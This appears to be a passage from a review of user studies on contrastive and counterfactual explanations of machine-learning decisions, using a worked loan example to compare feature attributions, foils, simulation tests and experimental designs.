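# User Studies of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanations of Model Decisions

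## What these explanations say and what the experiments measure

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Many of its methods briefly explain a single decision, such as why a bank's model turned down an application or why an image classifier labelled a photograph "bee". Much of this work concerns two related kinds of explanation. A contrastive explanation tells people why a model produced one outcome rather than another by citing what made the difference. A counterfactual explanation uses a statement or example to show a change to the input that would have changed the model's output.

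Part of the appeal of these explanations comes from a claim in philosophy and psychology that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. To test whether the explanations help people, researchers run user studies, which are controlled experiments where participants work through a model's decisions with and without the explanations. The results are mixed. They are also hard to compare at first sight, because researchers use the names of the explanations loosely and have used "help" to mean at least six things.

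### One refused loan, several explanations

Suppose a lender's model has three possible outputs: refusal, a small loan and a full loan. It computes a score for each, and the highest score wins. Write *i* for the applicant's income in units of €10,000 and *m* for the number of missed payments. The scores are:

- refusal: 0
- small loan: 0.5*i* − 2*m*
- full loan: 3*i* − 2*m* − 8

An applicant who earns €30,000 and has missed one payment (*i* = 3, *m* = 1) scores 9 − 2 − 8 = −1 for the full loan and 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 for the small one. Both scores are negative, so the output is a refusal.

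The *fact* is the outcome that occurred, and the *foil* is the alternative someone compares it with. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that drew on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to each other, Miller (2018) adopts these terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. In the loan case, the fact is the refusal, and there are two possible foils. People often leave the foil unspoken, which can make a true answer useless. Miller gives the example of someone asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

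Under Lipton's Difference Condition, a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in what led to the foil not happening. Miller (2018) defines this condition formally in *Contrastive Explanation* and illustrates it with a program that classifies insects and spiders. A good answer to why the program labeled an image a bee rather than a fly cites the animal's stinger and four wings. It leaves out the six legs, even though the program requires them for a bee, because a fly also has six.

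Missed payments in the loan model can have the same role as the six legs. Subtracting the small loan's score from the full loan's score leaves 2.5*i* − 8, which does not contain *m*. So a customer who received the full loan and asks why it was not the small one should hear only about income, even though each missed payment takes two points off both scores. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) use the same subtraction on neural networks that sort text into many classes. The last layer of such a network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the same internal numbers. Subtracting the foil's weights from the fact's weights leaves a single direction that decides between the two classes, and anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. Because each foil has its own subtraction, a biography that the network labels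 "dentist" can get one explanation against "accountant" and a different one against "surgeon".

Measuring how much income and the missed payment mattered requires a feature attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to an output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes SHAP, a method that gives each feature a number so that the model's average output plus all the numbers equals the output for the case at hand. If the model is a weighted sum of its features, as this one is, and the features vary independently, each feature's number is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

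Take an average applicant with an income of €40,000 and no missed payments (*i* = 4, *m* = 0), who scores 4 for the full loan and 2 for the small one and so gets the full loan. Measured against this person, the refused applicant's numbers are:

| Question | Income | Missed payment | Change in the loan's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why not the full loan? | 3 × (3 − 4) = −3 | −2 × (1 − 0) = −2 | from 4 to −1 |
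| Why not the small loan? | 0.5 × (3 − 4) = −0.5 | −2 × (1 − 0) = −2 | from 2 to −0.5 |

Income matters most for the first question and the missed payment for the second, although the applicant and the refusal are the same in both. Because refusal always scores 0, each loan's score is also the gap between that loan and refusal, so the two rows are contrastive explanations as well as feature attributions. An attribution for the refusal's own score would be empty, because neither income nor missed payments can change it. If the lender converted the scores to probabilities, an attribution for the probability of refusal would not be empty, but it would combine the two comparisons in one list. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, object to ordinary attributions for language models for much the same reason. A language model picks its next word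 from tens of thousands of candidates, and a single list of scores combines the evidence against all of them.

The explanation also depends on the comparison person. If the average applicant is replaced with a neighbour who earns €35,000, has missed no payments and also gets the full loan, income contributes −1.5 to the refused applicant's full-loan score and the missed payment still contributes −2, so the missed payment now counts for more than income. Miller distinguishes two kinds of question. "Why was I refused rather than given the full loan?" compares the refusal with a foil, an outcome that never happened. "Why was I refused when my neighbour got the full loan?" compares it with the neighbour's outcome, which did happen and which he calls a *surrogate*. The figures in the table depend on both a foil and a real or typical person, and a reader who does not know whom the designer picked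 can easily misread them.

Counterfactual explanations need no weights and no average. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define them as statements of a fixed form: the model returned this score because certain variables had these values, and if they had had those other values, with everything else constant, it would have returned that other score. They had in mind people who want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and who have no use for the model's internals. The refused applicant could receive either of these:

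- If your income had been €35,000, you would have received the full loan. (The full loan scores 0.5 and the small loan −0.25.)
- If you had missed no payment, you would have received the small loan. (The small loan scores 1.5 and the full loan 1.)

Wachter and colleagues say the change should ideally be as small as possible. €35,000 is a round figure, and any income just over €33,333 would be enough. But they also allow that several different counterfactuals may inform a person better than the single nearest one. When the changes are of different kinds, it isn't obvious which is smallest. *Explain it in the Same Way!* (2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who could either earn $500 more a month, or earn $400 more, cancel a credit card and put up some property as collateral.

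### Where contrastive and counterfactual explanations part company

The terms *contrastive* and *counterfactual* are easy to confuse because a foil is also contrary to fact. Miller uses "foil" for a different outcome and "counterfactual" for a different cause. Yin and Neubig make a similar distinction. For them, a contrastive explanation is about why the model produced one output instead of another, and a counterfactual explanation is about how to change the input to make the other output more likely. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) points out that much of the literature still uses the two terms as near-synonyms.

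This difference matters when there are three outcomes. An applicant who asks "why not the full loan?" might be told that the decision would have changed without the missed payment. That is true but does not answer the question, because removing the missed payment leads to the small loan. It raises the full loan's score relative to refusal from −1 to 1, but raises the small loan's to 1.5. The contrastive answer correctly gives the missed payment's contribution as −2, but does not show that removing it leads to the small loan. The applicant also could not guess from the weights that, with one missed payment, no income would lead to the small loan. The small loan scores above refusal only if income exceeds €40,000, and at those incomes the full loan scores higher than the small one.

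If the model had no small-loan outcome, the full loan would be the only alternative to the current decision, so both counterfactuals above would answer the only possible contrastive question. *Explain it in the Same Way!* relies on this when it drops the target outcome from its notation for two-class problems. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, likewise treat contrastive and counterfactual explanations as distinct when there are several classes, but less clearly so when there are two.

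Even then, the two explanations differ. The applicant cannot learn from the contributions −3 and −2 how far the case lies from the decision boundary, the line in the space of possible inputs where the model's output switches from one class to another. The €35,000 figure gives some information about that distance but does not show how income weighs against missed payments. A complete contrastive explanation would remove this difference. It would list all the causes that separate fact from foil, and Miller proves that replacing them with the foil's versions produces the foil. In practice people get partial lists, and Lipton considered it an advantage of contrastive questions that a partial list can answer them.

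This affects how far a given experiment bears on the claim about contrast. Several well-known studies used models with only two outputs, so their results largely don't distinguish contrastive explanations from counterfactual ones. Buçinca and colleagues used a task with seven possible answers, so they had to choose a foil and could choose it well or badly.

### What counts as helping

The most direct test of whether someone understands a model is to ask them to predict its output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two versions of this test. In one, *forward simulation*, a person predicts the model's output on a new input. For example, someone who has studied a few of the lender's decisions might be asked to predict the decision for an applicant with an income of €50,000 and two missed payments. The right answer is "full loan"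 (15 − 4 − 8 = 3), whether or not the applicant would repay, because the task is to predict the model's decision even when that decision is a mistake.

In *counterfactual simulation* a person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output after an edit to the input. For example, the person sees the refused applicant again with the missed payment removed, and the right answer is "small loan". In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, which was harder, people had to work out what to change to reach a desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, supplied the edit and asked for a prediction because that is easier to run at scale, and the name now refers to their version. The test suits counterfactual explanations in particular, but these explanations can easily give the answer away by accident, which is one reason such tests need careful design.

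A person might know what a model relies on without being able to predict its output. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, therefore asked people to find the features an image model uses. Participants looked at computer-generated animals built from blocks and marked each of five attributes, such as the position of the legs or the colour of the background, as relevant or irrelevant to the model. Because the researchers controlled the image generator, they could score the answers by changing one attribute at a time and recording how often the model's output flipped. It flipped about 42% of the time for the legs, 7% for the animal's colour, 4% for the shape of the blocks and 3% for the background.

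The last two figures are uncomfortably close, but the researchers counted shape as relevant and background as irrelevant. The justification is that making the blocks rounder tended to push the model towards the same class, whereas changing the background pushed it towards one class in some images and the other class in others. So even with a synthetic dataset, the researchers had to decide what counts as a model using a feature.

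Other studies examine what people do with a model's advice. *Appropriate reliance* means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Over-reliance* means following it when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers cannot distinguish these behaviors by accuracy alone, a problem that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises for systems that are usually correct. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, with suggestions from an AI that was right in 10 of 14 cases. In earlier trials, people without AI help had scored about 30%. A participant who copied every suggestion would have scored 71% without ever telling good advice from bad.

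Counting how often people agree with wrong advice is better, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement includes cases where a person's own judgement happened to match the machine's. When the researchers in the exercise study wanted the AI to be wrong, they had it suggest the answer that a statistical model predicted lay people were most likely to pick, so some of those who "followed" it would presumably have given that answer anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking participants for a decision before showing them the advice, but people tend to dislike that procedure.

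Advice may also leave people better or worse at the task after it is removed. To measure *later unaided skill*, Buçinca and colleagues gave everyone five cases without AI, then the 14 assisted cases, then five more without AI, and compared scores on the final five after adjusting for scores on the first five. This measures how well people learned the task. A gain in skill is weak evidence that they understand the model, because they could learn a good deal about exercise and very little about how the AI arrived at its suggestions.

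Finally, researchers ask people for their opinions, usually on a numbered scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The questions vary between studies. Hase and Bansal asked how well an explanation revealed the reasons for the model's behaviour, Yin and Neubig asked after each prediction whether the explanation had been useful in making it, and Buçinca and colleagues asked about feelings of competence, freedom of choice, and connection to and trust in the AI. Trust ratings are particularly hard to interpret as a measure of success, because more trust is an improvement only if the trust is warranted.

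### Control conditions and who sees what

People can learn to predict a model's outputs without explanations. In the experiment by Hase and Bansal, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and no explanations. They then correctly predicted about 63% of its outputs on film reviews and 71% on records of people's incomes, where guessing would get about half right. A study that showed explanations to everyone and reported 70% correct would therefore tell us almost nothing about whether the explanations helped. Studies need a *control condition*, a group or phase in which people see the same cases without the explanation under test. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines this comparison for counterfactual simulation. A predictor P first gives an answer P(*x*, *y*, *x*′) from the original input, its output and the edited input, and then an answer P(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′)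 with the explanation *e* added. The effect of the explanation is the difference in accuracy between the two.

The meaning of a difference between groups depends on what the control group sees. Sixt and colleagues showed their control group a grid of 50 images sorted by the model's score and kept the number of images constant across groups, so the study tested whether explanations helped more than plain examples. Buçinca and colleagues had one group with no AI and another that received the AI's suggestion with ordinary reasons in its favour. If people who saw contrastive explanations outperform the group without AI, the AI's suggestions may be the reason. Only a comparison with the group given ordinary reasons isolates the effect of the contrast. Another group, whose foils the researchers picked at random, tests whether the choice of foil matters.

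In a *between-subjects* design, each person experiences one condition, and the researchers compare groups. Random assignment makes it unlikely that, for example, the more numerate participants all receive counterfactuals. The design needs many people because large differences between individuals make the effect of a condition harder to detect. Buçinca and colleagues calculated that they needed 548 participants across five groups for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, and analysed 628. In a *within-subjects* design, each person experiences several conditions, and the researchers compare that person's results across them, which removes much of the variation between individuals. Hase and Bansal were able to use only 32 students because they tested each one before and after the explanations.

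But people who do a task twice may improve through practice. Hase and Bansal showed explanations to all their students in the second round, so they could not measure how much a second look at the same cases would have helped by itself. The exercise study combines the two designs. Everybody took the opening and closing tests, and the researchers could use the group without AI to measure how much people improve just by doing the task.

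How to interpret a null result also depends on sample size. Hase and Bansal's 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how precisely a study has estimated an effect, extend roughly 8 to 13 percentage points on either side of each estimate. A test of that size could easily fail to detect a five-point improvement in accuracy, which many designers would welcome.

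## Three views on whether contrast helps people understand

How surprising a null result is in these experiments depends on what one expected contrast to do. Some researchers hold that explanation is contrastive by nature, so explanations of AI should be contrastive too. Others treat counterfactuals as one format among several, and object that their advantages were mostly assumed until someone tested them. Still others think contrast helps only when the foil (the alternative outcome used for comparison) is the one the person had in mind. These positions overlap, and some of the psychologists who supplied the theory behind counterfactual explanations also ran experiments whose results fit it poorly.

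### Why-questions already contain a contrast

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), which shares its title with Miller's later paper, Lipton takes explaining an event to mean giving its cause. But every event has many causes, and most of them don't explain it. Lipton's *Making a Difference* begins with a fire that needed both oxygen and a spark, though normally only the spark explains it. The right cause to mention also depends on who is asking. An Indian peasant may blame a famine on drought, while someone at the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to stock enough food. Lipton suggests that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one when other countries with a drought did not. The lack of food reserves better explains that difference.

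Under Lipton's Difference Condition, we explain why the fact occurred rather than the foil by citing a cause of the fact that has nothing corresponding to it on the foil's side. A controlled experiment uses the same logic, comparing two cases that are alike in every respect except one. Lipton arrives at this condition by rejecting two simpler accounts. The first explains the fact by itself and then notes that the foil could not have happened as well. But people can sensibly ask why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, even though both men could have developed it. The second account, from the philosopher David Lewis, cites a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis said he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. Lipton asks us to suppose that Oxford had invited him too. The Monash invitation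 would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain his choice. It meets the Difference Condition only if Oxford did not invite him.

Lipton argues that a contrastive explanation can be better than a complete one. Suppose a car is belching black smoke and its owner has a full account of the smoke's causes. Many of those causes also make the car run, so removing one of them may stop the engine from running. The owner would do better to ask why the car is smoking when it used to run cleanly. The answer has to leave out whatever the two conditions share, so it will probably point to something worth fixing.

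Lipton argues that "why did this happen?" is partly a question about how the past would have differed if it hadn't happened, and that this question is usually hopelessly vague. A runner who won a race, for example, could have lost it in too many ways. A specific foil, such as losing to Christie, picks out one of them, which Lipton calls focusing. It also holds constant whatever the actual case and the foil share, including similarities the questioner doesn't know about, which he calls fixing.

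His Difference Condition does not settle which difference an explanation should mention when several separate the fact from the foil, as is usual with a machine-learning model. The refused loan applicant differs from the neighbour with the full loan in both income and missed payments, and both differences look like good answers to "why the neighbour and not me?" The difference in missed payments contributes more to the gap between their scores for the full loan. But the applicant would have received the full loan with the neighbour's income alone, and only the small loan with the neighbour's payment record alone.

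Psychologists came to similar conclusions by thinking about conversation. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argues that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than" that the listener has to infer. His example is why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan. If the contrast is with defeating Japan by conventional means, the answer is the lives that would have been lost in a campaign across the Pacific islands. If the contrast is with North Korea, which the United States did not bomb in this way in 1951, the answer is that in 1945 it had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. The war with Japan was also a necessary condition, but it would have been present in the conventional campaign too, so it is treated as background. Hilton concludes that researchers should study the question and its answer together, since people can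 use the same words to ask about different causes.

Miller carried this work into AI. He listed the contrastive nature of explanation first among four findings that he believed most AI researchers did not know. He gives two practical reasons for using contrastive explanations. A designer can answer a contrastive question without identifying every cause of the output, and someone who names a foil has pointed to the part of the model they don't understand. He also thinks people are "cognitively wired" to process contrastive explanations, so lay people will arguably find them more intuitive and valuable.

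Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) used the argument in *Explaining Explanations in AI* to criticize the methods then in use, most of which approximate a complicated model with a simple one. They compare these approximations to Newtonian physics, which is useful to engineers because they know where it is inaccurate. A lay person who doesn't know the limits of an approximation may be falsely reassured by it. In their view, the answer to a why-question about a model should be contrastive, selective and open to further questions.

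Another proposal is that to understand a counterfactual such as "if Mary had weighed 80 kg instead of 75, she would have been under the limit", a person has to think about two possibilities, compare them and work out what caused the difference. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite eye-tracking research in support. People looked at one image on a screen when they heard a causal statement, but at several when they heard a counterfactual. People also make some difficult inferences more readily from counterfactuals than from the corresponding factual statements. Miller describes another eye-tracking experiment, by Gerstenberg and colleagues, in which people watched two balls collide and their gaze followed the path that one ball would have taken without the collision. According to Miller, though, they had been asked to work out that path, so the experiment is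 weaker evidence about what people do without being asked to imagine an alternative.

If counterfactuals make people compare possibilities, they might lead people to think harder about a model's decision and so understand it better. Warren and colleagues predicted this before running their experiment.

### Counterfactuals as one format among several

The prediction was only half right. People who saw counterfactuals predicted an app's decisions more accurately than people who saw no explanation, but no more accurately than people who saw plain causal statements, such as that John was over the limit because he drank five units. On this evidence, a counterfactual looks like one useful format alongside rules, examples and feature attributions. A designer who prefers it needs evidence that it works better for the task at hand.

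For a long time there was little such evidence, although researchers had proposed more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals. A 2021 review of 117 papers on the subject found that 36 (31%) included some kind of user study and 21% tested a specific counterfactual method on people. Warren and colleagues slightly misquote the review, giving 21% as the share with any user testing. Only about 7% of the papers went further and tested the properties that were supposed to make one method better than another. Researchers called their counterfactuals "good" because they were close to the original case, changed few features, or changed only things a person could act on, but they mostly relied on intuition to connect these properties to human understanding.

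A lack of tests doesn't show that a method fails, and most of the studies in the review that did test people found some benefit. But these studies usually compared an explanation with no explanation, so their results equally support the view that any relevant information helps.

Psychological evidence also gives the sceptics some support, because thinking about two possibilities takes more work than thinking about one. When people reflect on an imagined bad event, they spontaneously produce about twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. Warren and colleagues also describe a study in which people judged whether editing the input would change a system's recommendation. They were slower and less accurate than when they predicted the recommendation directly from the features, and they rated the task as harder. The study compared counterfactual simulation with forward simulation,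 so its results concern the difficulty of answering a counterfactual question. Reading a counterfactual that someone else has worked out may well be easier. Still, these results give some reason to doubt the common assumption among designers that counterfactuals are an effortless format.

Another objection, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that a single counterfactual gives the reader only one point on the other side of the decision boundary, and many different boundaries pass between that point and the original case. For example, the applicant learns that an income of €35,000 would have brought the full loan. A second lender might ignore missed payments and give the full loan to everyone with an income over €33,333 and nothing to everyone else. This lender would also refuse the applicant and could give the same counterfactual, word for word. But the two lenders would treat some other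 applicants differently. The original lender would refuse someone with €35,000 and two missed payments (the full loan scores 10.5 − 4 − 8 = −1.5 and the small loan 1.75 − 4 = −2.25), while the second would grant the full loan. Someone who has seen only the one counterfactual can't tell which lender they are dealing with, so an experimenter who tests them on such cases should expect mistakes.

Someone who favours counterfactuals can fairly reply that every explanation of a single decision has this limit. Mittelstadt and colleagues make the general point that people learn about one segment of the model. They also show how feature attributions can hide a boundary, using an example adapted from Miller. Someone who believes an animal is a bee because it has six legs and four wings won't change their mind on hearing that it has three wings, since it has probably lost one. If it has two wings, they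 may decide it is a fly. Unlike a single number for the importance of wings, a counterfactual about two wings can express this difference. Several counterfactuals for the same decision would also narrow down where the boundary lies, though people would have more to read. So the objection is a reason not to expect much from one counterfactual, but it doesn't by itself favour another format.

### The foil has to be the one in the person's mind

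If, as Lipton and Hilton argue, changing the foil can turn a good answer into a bad one, then a contrastive explanation with the wrong foil may be no better than an explanation with no foil. It may even be worse, because the person could mistake it for an answer to their own question.

Miller thought that getting people to state an unspoken foil might be difficult or even infeasible, which would leave the designer to guess it. Miller also reports Lipton's argument against using the outcome simply not happening as the default foil. Explaining why something happened rather than not happening amounts to giving all its causes, so the explanation is no longer short.

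Buçinca and colleagues start from the view that people want to know how an outcome differs from an alternative they expected but often don't state, and that it is unclear whether existing methods correctly anticipate where people and models disagree. They therefore used data on lay people's mistakes to predict that alternative, the foil. Someone who takes this view can accept the whole philosophical case for contrast and still expect little from most contrastive systems.

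In a task with seven possible answers the problem is obvious. With two possible outputs it seems to go away, since there is only one other outcome to ask about, but the person may still have a particular comparison in mind. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, wrote three contrasting explanations for the same refused loan:

- You would have got the loan if you had been employed with an income over $40,000.
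- You are unemployed, and a customer who got the loan was employed and earned $32,500 more than you.
- You got a loan two years ago, when you were employed and earned over $40,000, and now you have no income.

All three comparisons have the same fact and the same alternative outcome, but in Lipton's terms they hold different things constant. The comparison with oneself two years ago holds constant whatever has not changed since, so it suits someone who wonders what has gone wrong in that time. It would be of little use to someone who suspects that the bank treats other customers better.

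A person may also have no foil at all. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that every plain why-question has an implicit foil. They think people ask plain questions mostly out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. If they are right, a participant who finds the model's output unsurprising has no use for a contrast, and an experiment that averages over surprising and unsurprising outputs will underestimate how much contrast can help. Khalifa would disagree, writing "I am a card-carrying explanatory contrastivist, and you should be too" and pointing to work on contrast in chemistry, biology and neuroscience.

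This position can excuse any null result, because its defenders can always say the researchers picked the wrong foils. To avoid this, researchers need to identify people's foils in a way that doesn't depend on whether the explanation worked. For instance, they could ask participants what output they expect before showing them the model's, then compare explanations that use the expected output as the foil with explanations that use a random foil. If random foils work equally well, the foil a person has in mind doesn't matter much.

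### Four claims that are easy to run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four claims as one, though each needs its own evidence. The claims are that people ask contrastive questions, that they prefer contrastive answers, that such answers help them understand a model better, and that algorithm-generated counterfactuals provide the contrast they wanted.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
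|---|---|---|
| People ask contrastively | People accept different answers when researchers change the foil | People mostly ask how the model works in general, or accept the same answer whatever the foil |
| People prefer contrastive answers | People choose them over other answers of equal length and detail | People choose complete lists of causes, or similar cases, at least as often |
| Contrastive answers improve understanding | People predict the model better than others who saw equally informative answers without a contrast | Accuracy is the same in a study large enough to detect a useful difference |
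| Algorithms supply the contrast people want | Generated counterfactuals match the outcomes and changes that people name before seeing them | People name other outcomes or changes, or reject the generated ones as beside the point |

Transcripts of people's questions can't alone settle whether the claim in the first row is true. If every "why?" counts as a contrastive question with an unstated foil, no transcript could count against the claim. Hilton's examples suggest that a better test is whether the right answer changes with the foil.

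Papers often substitute one claim for another. *Explainable AI* (2017) first states that explanations are contrastive, then corrects this to "why-questions are contrastive", which is a claim about what people ask. Mittelstadt and colleagues give "How could I alter the data to get outcome X?" as an example of a search for a contrastive explanation, although in the terms used here the answer would be a counterfactual. Warren and colleagues say that one of the main arguments for using counterfactuals in explainable AI is that explanation is supposedly contrastive. That argument depends on all four claims, but the philosophy mainly supports the first.

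The form of a question determines which answers are relevant, but people can want more than a relevant answer. An applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan rather than granting it may want to see everything the bank considered, in case one of the figures is wrong. Miller argues that lay people will find contrastive explanations more valuable. This is a reasonable prediction about what people want, but it could be false.

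Ahn and colleagues tested this by analysing responses from 698 adults in the United States, each of whom read about one of six situations, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. Participants ranked six explanations of the AI's decision: the three kinds of contrast above, a complete list of causes, and two comparisons with a similar case that had the same outcome. The contrasting explanations were not the most preferred overall or the ones people found easiest to understand, and the rankings varied with the situation and the person.

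This is fair but not decisive evidence against a general preference for contrast. The contrasting explanations were all short and the complete list was long, so some people may have been choosing based on the amount of detail. The participants also ranked ready-made answers to a question they hadn't asked, so the study provides little evidence about how people would rate an answer to their own foil.

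People are poor judges of their own understanding. *Good Explanations in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Byrne, 2023) describes experiments in which people believe they understand a system very well until they have to explain how it works, then notice the gaps and lower their estimates. People can therefore like an explanation without learning from it. In the study by Warren and colleagues, counterfactuals led to more satisfaction and trust than causal statements, but not to greater accuracy. Conversely, if counterfactuals help by making people think harder, some people might learn from them but dislike the experience.

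Even an ideal answer to a contrastive question may be a poor guide to the model's other decisions. Hilton's own work suggests why. Suppose Paul helps Linda today. He has hardly ever helped her before, but he helps almost everyone else, and almost everyone else helps her. When researchers ask people for the cause in cases like this, most cite the occasion, because it differs from the past. But people would probably also conclude from what Paul's actions have in common that he is helpful. In Hilton's view, people explain a single event by looking for a difference and infer a general tendency by looking for agreement across cases. Forward simulation largely tests whether someone has grasped a general tendency.

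The loan model has the same gap. The correct explanation of why a customer received the full loan rather than the small one leaves out missed payments. But missed payments help determine whether an applicant gets any loan, so a customer who has not been told about them will predict refusals badly. Lipton admired contrastive explanations because they leave out whatever the fact and the foil share, but a person needs some of that information to predict the next case.

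Even if well-chosen contrasts improve understanding, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change across a decision boundary may not find them, since the mathematically smallest change need not be one that people would think of. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people imagining how an accident could have been avoided rarely changed a continuous quantity such as time or speed. Most counterfactual methods, however, treat continuous quantities and categories alike. They also tend to favour changes to few features, while participants in one study seemed to prefer explanations that changed three or four. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warns that counterfactuals are not all equally helpful and recommends that designers study the ones people create for themselves.

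If people in an experiment learn nothing from an algorithm's counterfactuals, contrast may be useless to them, or the algorithm may have picked bad examples. Researchers can tell which is true by adding a group that sees counterfactuals written by people who know the task. If only that group improves, the algorithm picked bad examples.

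## Do people ask for and give contrastive explanations?

Philosophers have mostly used well-chosen examples to argue that people ask for and give contrastive explanations. Psychologists and computer scientists have only recently begun to test this claim by studying how people interpret questions, how they answer them, and which answers they choose.

### The unspoken half of a "why" question

Some questions include their foil, as when someone who expected a phone to ring asks why it didn't. In *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, Lim and Dey (2009) used scenarios about four real applications to find out what people want to know about software that senses its surroundings and acts without being asked. "Why not?" was one of several types of question, along with questions about how certain the application was and how to control it. A user has most reason to ask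 "why not?" when the software fails to do something they expected, which fits Van Bouwel and Weber's view that contrastive questions come from surprise. A plain "why did it do that?" is harder to classify because the foil, if there is one, is unstated.

Listeners can get the foil wrong. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses this story to introduce an experiment on how listeners infer a question's foil.

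The researchers recruited 200 people in the United States and wrote 15 short stories, three versions each of five scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. A group of 51 people chose what the questioner meant: why Sally rather than Frank opened it, why she opened it instead of leaving it closed, or why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning. The three versions differ in details that seem designed to favour different readings. If the air outside is hotter than inside, it is odd to open the window at all. If only Frank wants cooler air, it is odd that Sally opened it. If the air conditioning would work better, it is odd that she chose the window.

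The other participants read the same stories and judged the same alternatives, but answered different questions. One group said what could happen next, without knowing what Sally did. Another group knew that she had opened the window and picked the alternative closest to that. The last group also knew, and said what could have happened instead. The percentage of people who chose each of the 45 options (three per story) as the foil correlated most strongly with the percentage who said it could have happened instead (r = .82, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was .62 for closeness and .58 for what people expected beforehand.

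Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that listeners look for whatever the questioner would find surprising once the outcome is known. In one version of the window story, Frank is the one who wants cooler air, so at first he seems the most likely person to act. A reader who learns that Sally opened the window can infer that she is hot too, or is doing Frank a favour, but would still wonder why she didn't use the air conditioning.

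Some of the gap between .82 and .58 may come from the study's design. The people who judged what could happen next were the only ones who didn't know the outcome. "What could have happened instead?" is also nearly a paraphrase of the question about the foil, since every reading offered to the first group contained the word "instead". And the answers about what could happen next and what could have happened instead were correlated at .86, so the study can't separate them cleanly. Even so, prior expectations predicted individual foil choices worse than treating the three readings as equally likely. Designers who ask users what output they expect and use it as the foil may therefore choose the wrong one, because users who have seen the outcome may be wondering about something else.

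The experiment provides less support for the claim that people ask contrastively. All three readings contained a contrast, so someone who took the question as a plain request for Sally's reasons still had to choose a foil. Participants didn't ask any questions themselves, and no real questioner could say which reading was correct. The researchers also told participants to assume that the questioner knew everything they knew, which is rarely true when someone asks about a machine-learning model.

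People also disagreed a good deal. The researchers measured how well one half of the group's answers predicted the other half's. The result was about what one would expect if, in a typical story, 65% of people chose one reading, 25% another and 10% the third. If human listeners differ this much with only three options, a system that has to guess a user's foil will often guess wrong.

The researchers gave the same task to four language models, sampling 50 answers for each story. The most frequent answer from Llama-3.1-70B matched the most frequent human answer in 12 of the 15 stories. GPT-5.2 matched in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5, the average for random guessing. The models' foil choices were also loosely related to their own answers about what could have happened instead. Those answers explained 37% of the variation in foil choices for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen, compared with 67%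 for people.

On a measure that compares the full spread of answers, all four models did worse than guessing each answer equally often. Equal guessing would score 1.10, while Llama scored 1.65 and Qwen 2.63, and lower is better. But this measure heavily penalises consistency. If people split 65%, 25% and 10%, a model that gave the most popular answer all 50 times would still score about 1.6. The number of matching stories is therefore a better guide to whether a model finds the foil that most people find. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state their foil when they ask a chatbot why. That is sensible with any listener, though the evidence about these four models may not carry over to newer ones. The four models also had to answer with a single letter, which gave them no room to reason first.

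### Giving reasons with and without a foil

Another way to test the premise is to ask people for explanations and see whether naming a foil changes them. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, with 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. Some people marked the words that explained, for example, why a biography described a surgeon. Others marked the words that explained why it described a surgeon rather than a physician. Three people marked each biography in each setting.

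People marked about eight words on average when no foil was stated and four when one was. In one surgeon's biography, those who answered the plain question marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" (the treatment of the ear, nose and throat), while those given the foil "physician" marked neither. Lipton's Difference Condition predicts that people would leave out the degree, because physicians have one too.

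But the choice of words did not otherwise seem to depend much on the question. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the two settings ranged from 0.4 to 0.73 depending on the occupation. It was lowest for physicians and highest for dentists, whose biographies always contained an obvious word such as "dental". People who had answered the same question agreed with each other about as much. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively.

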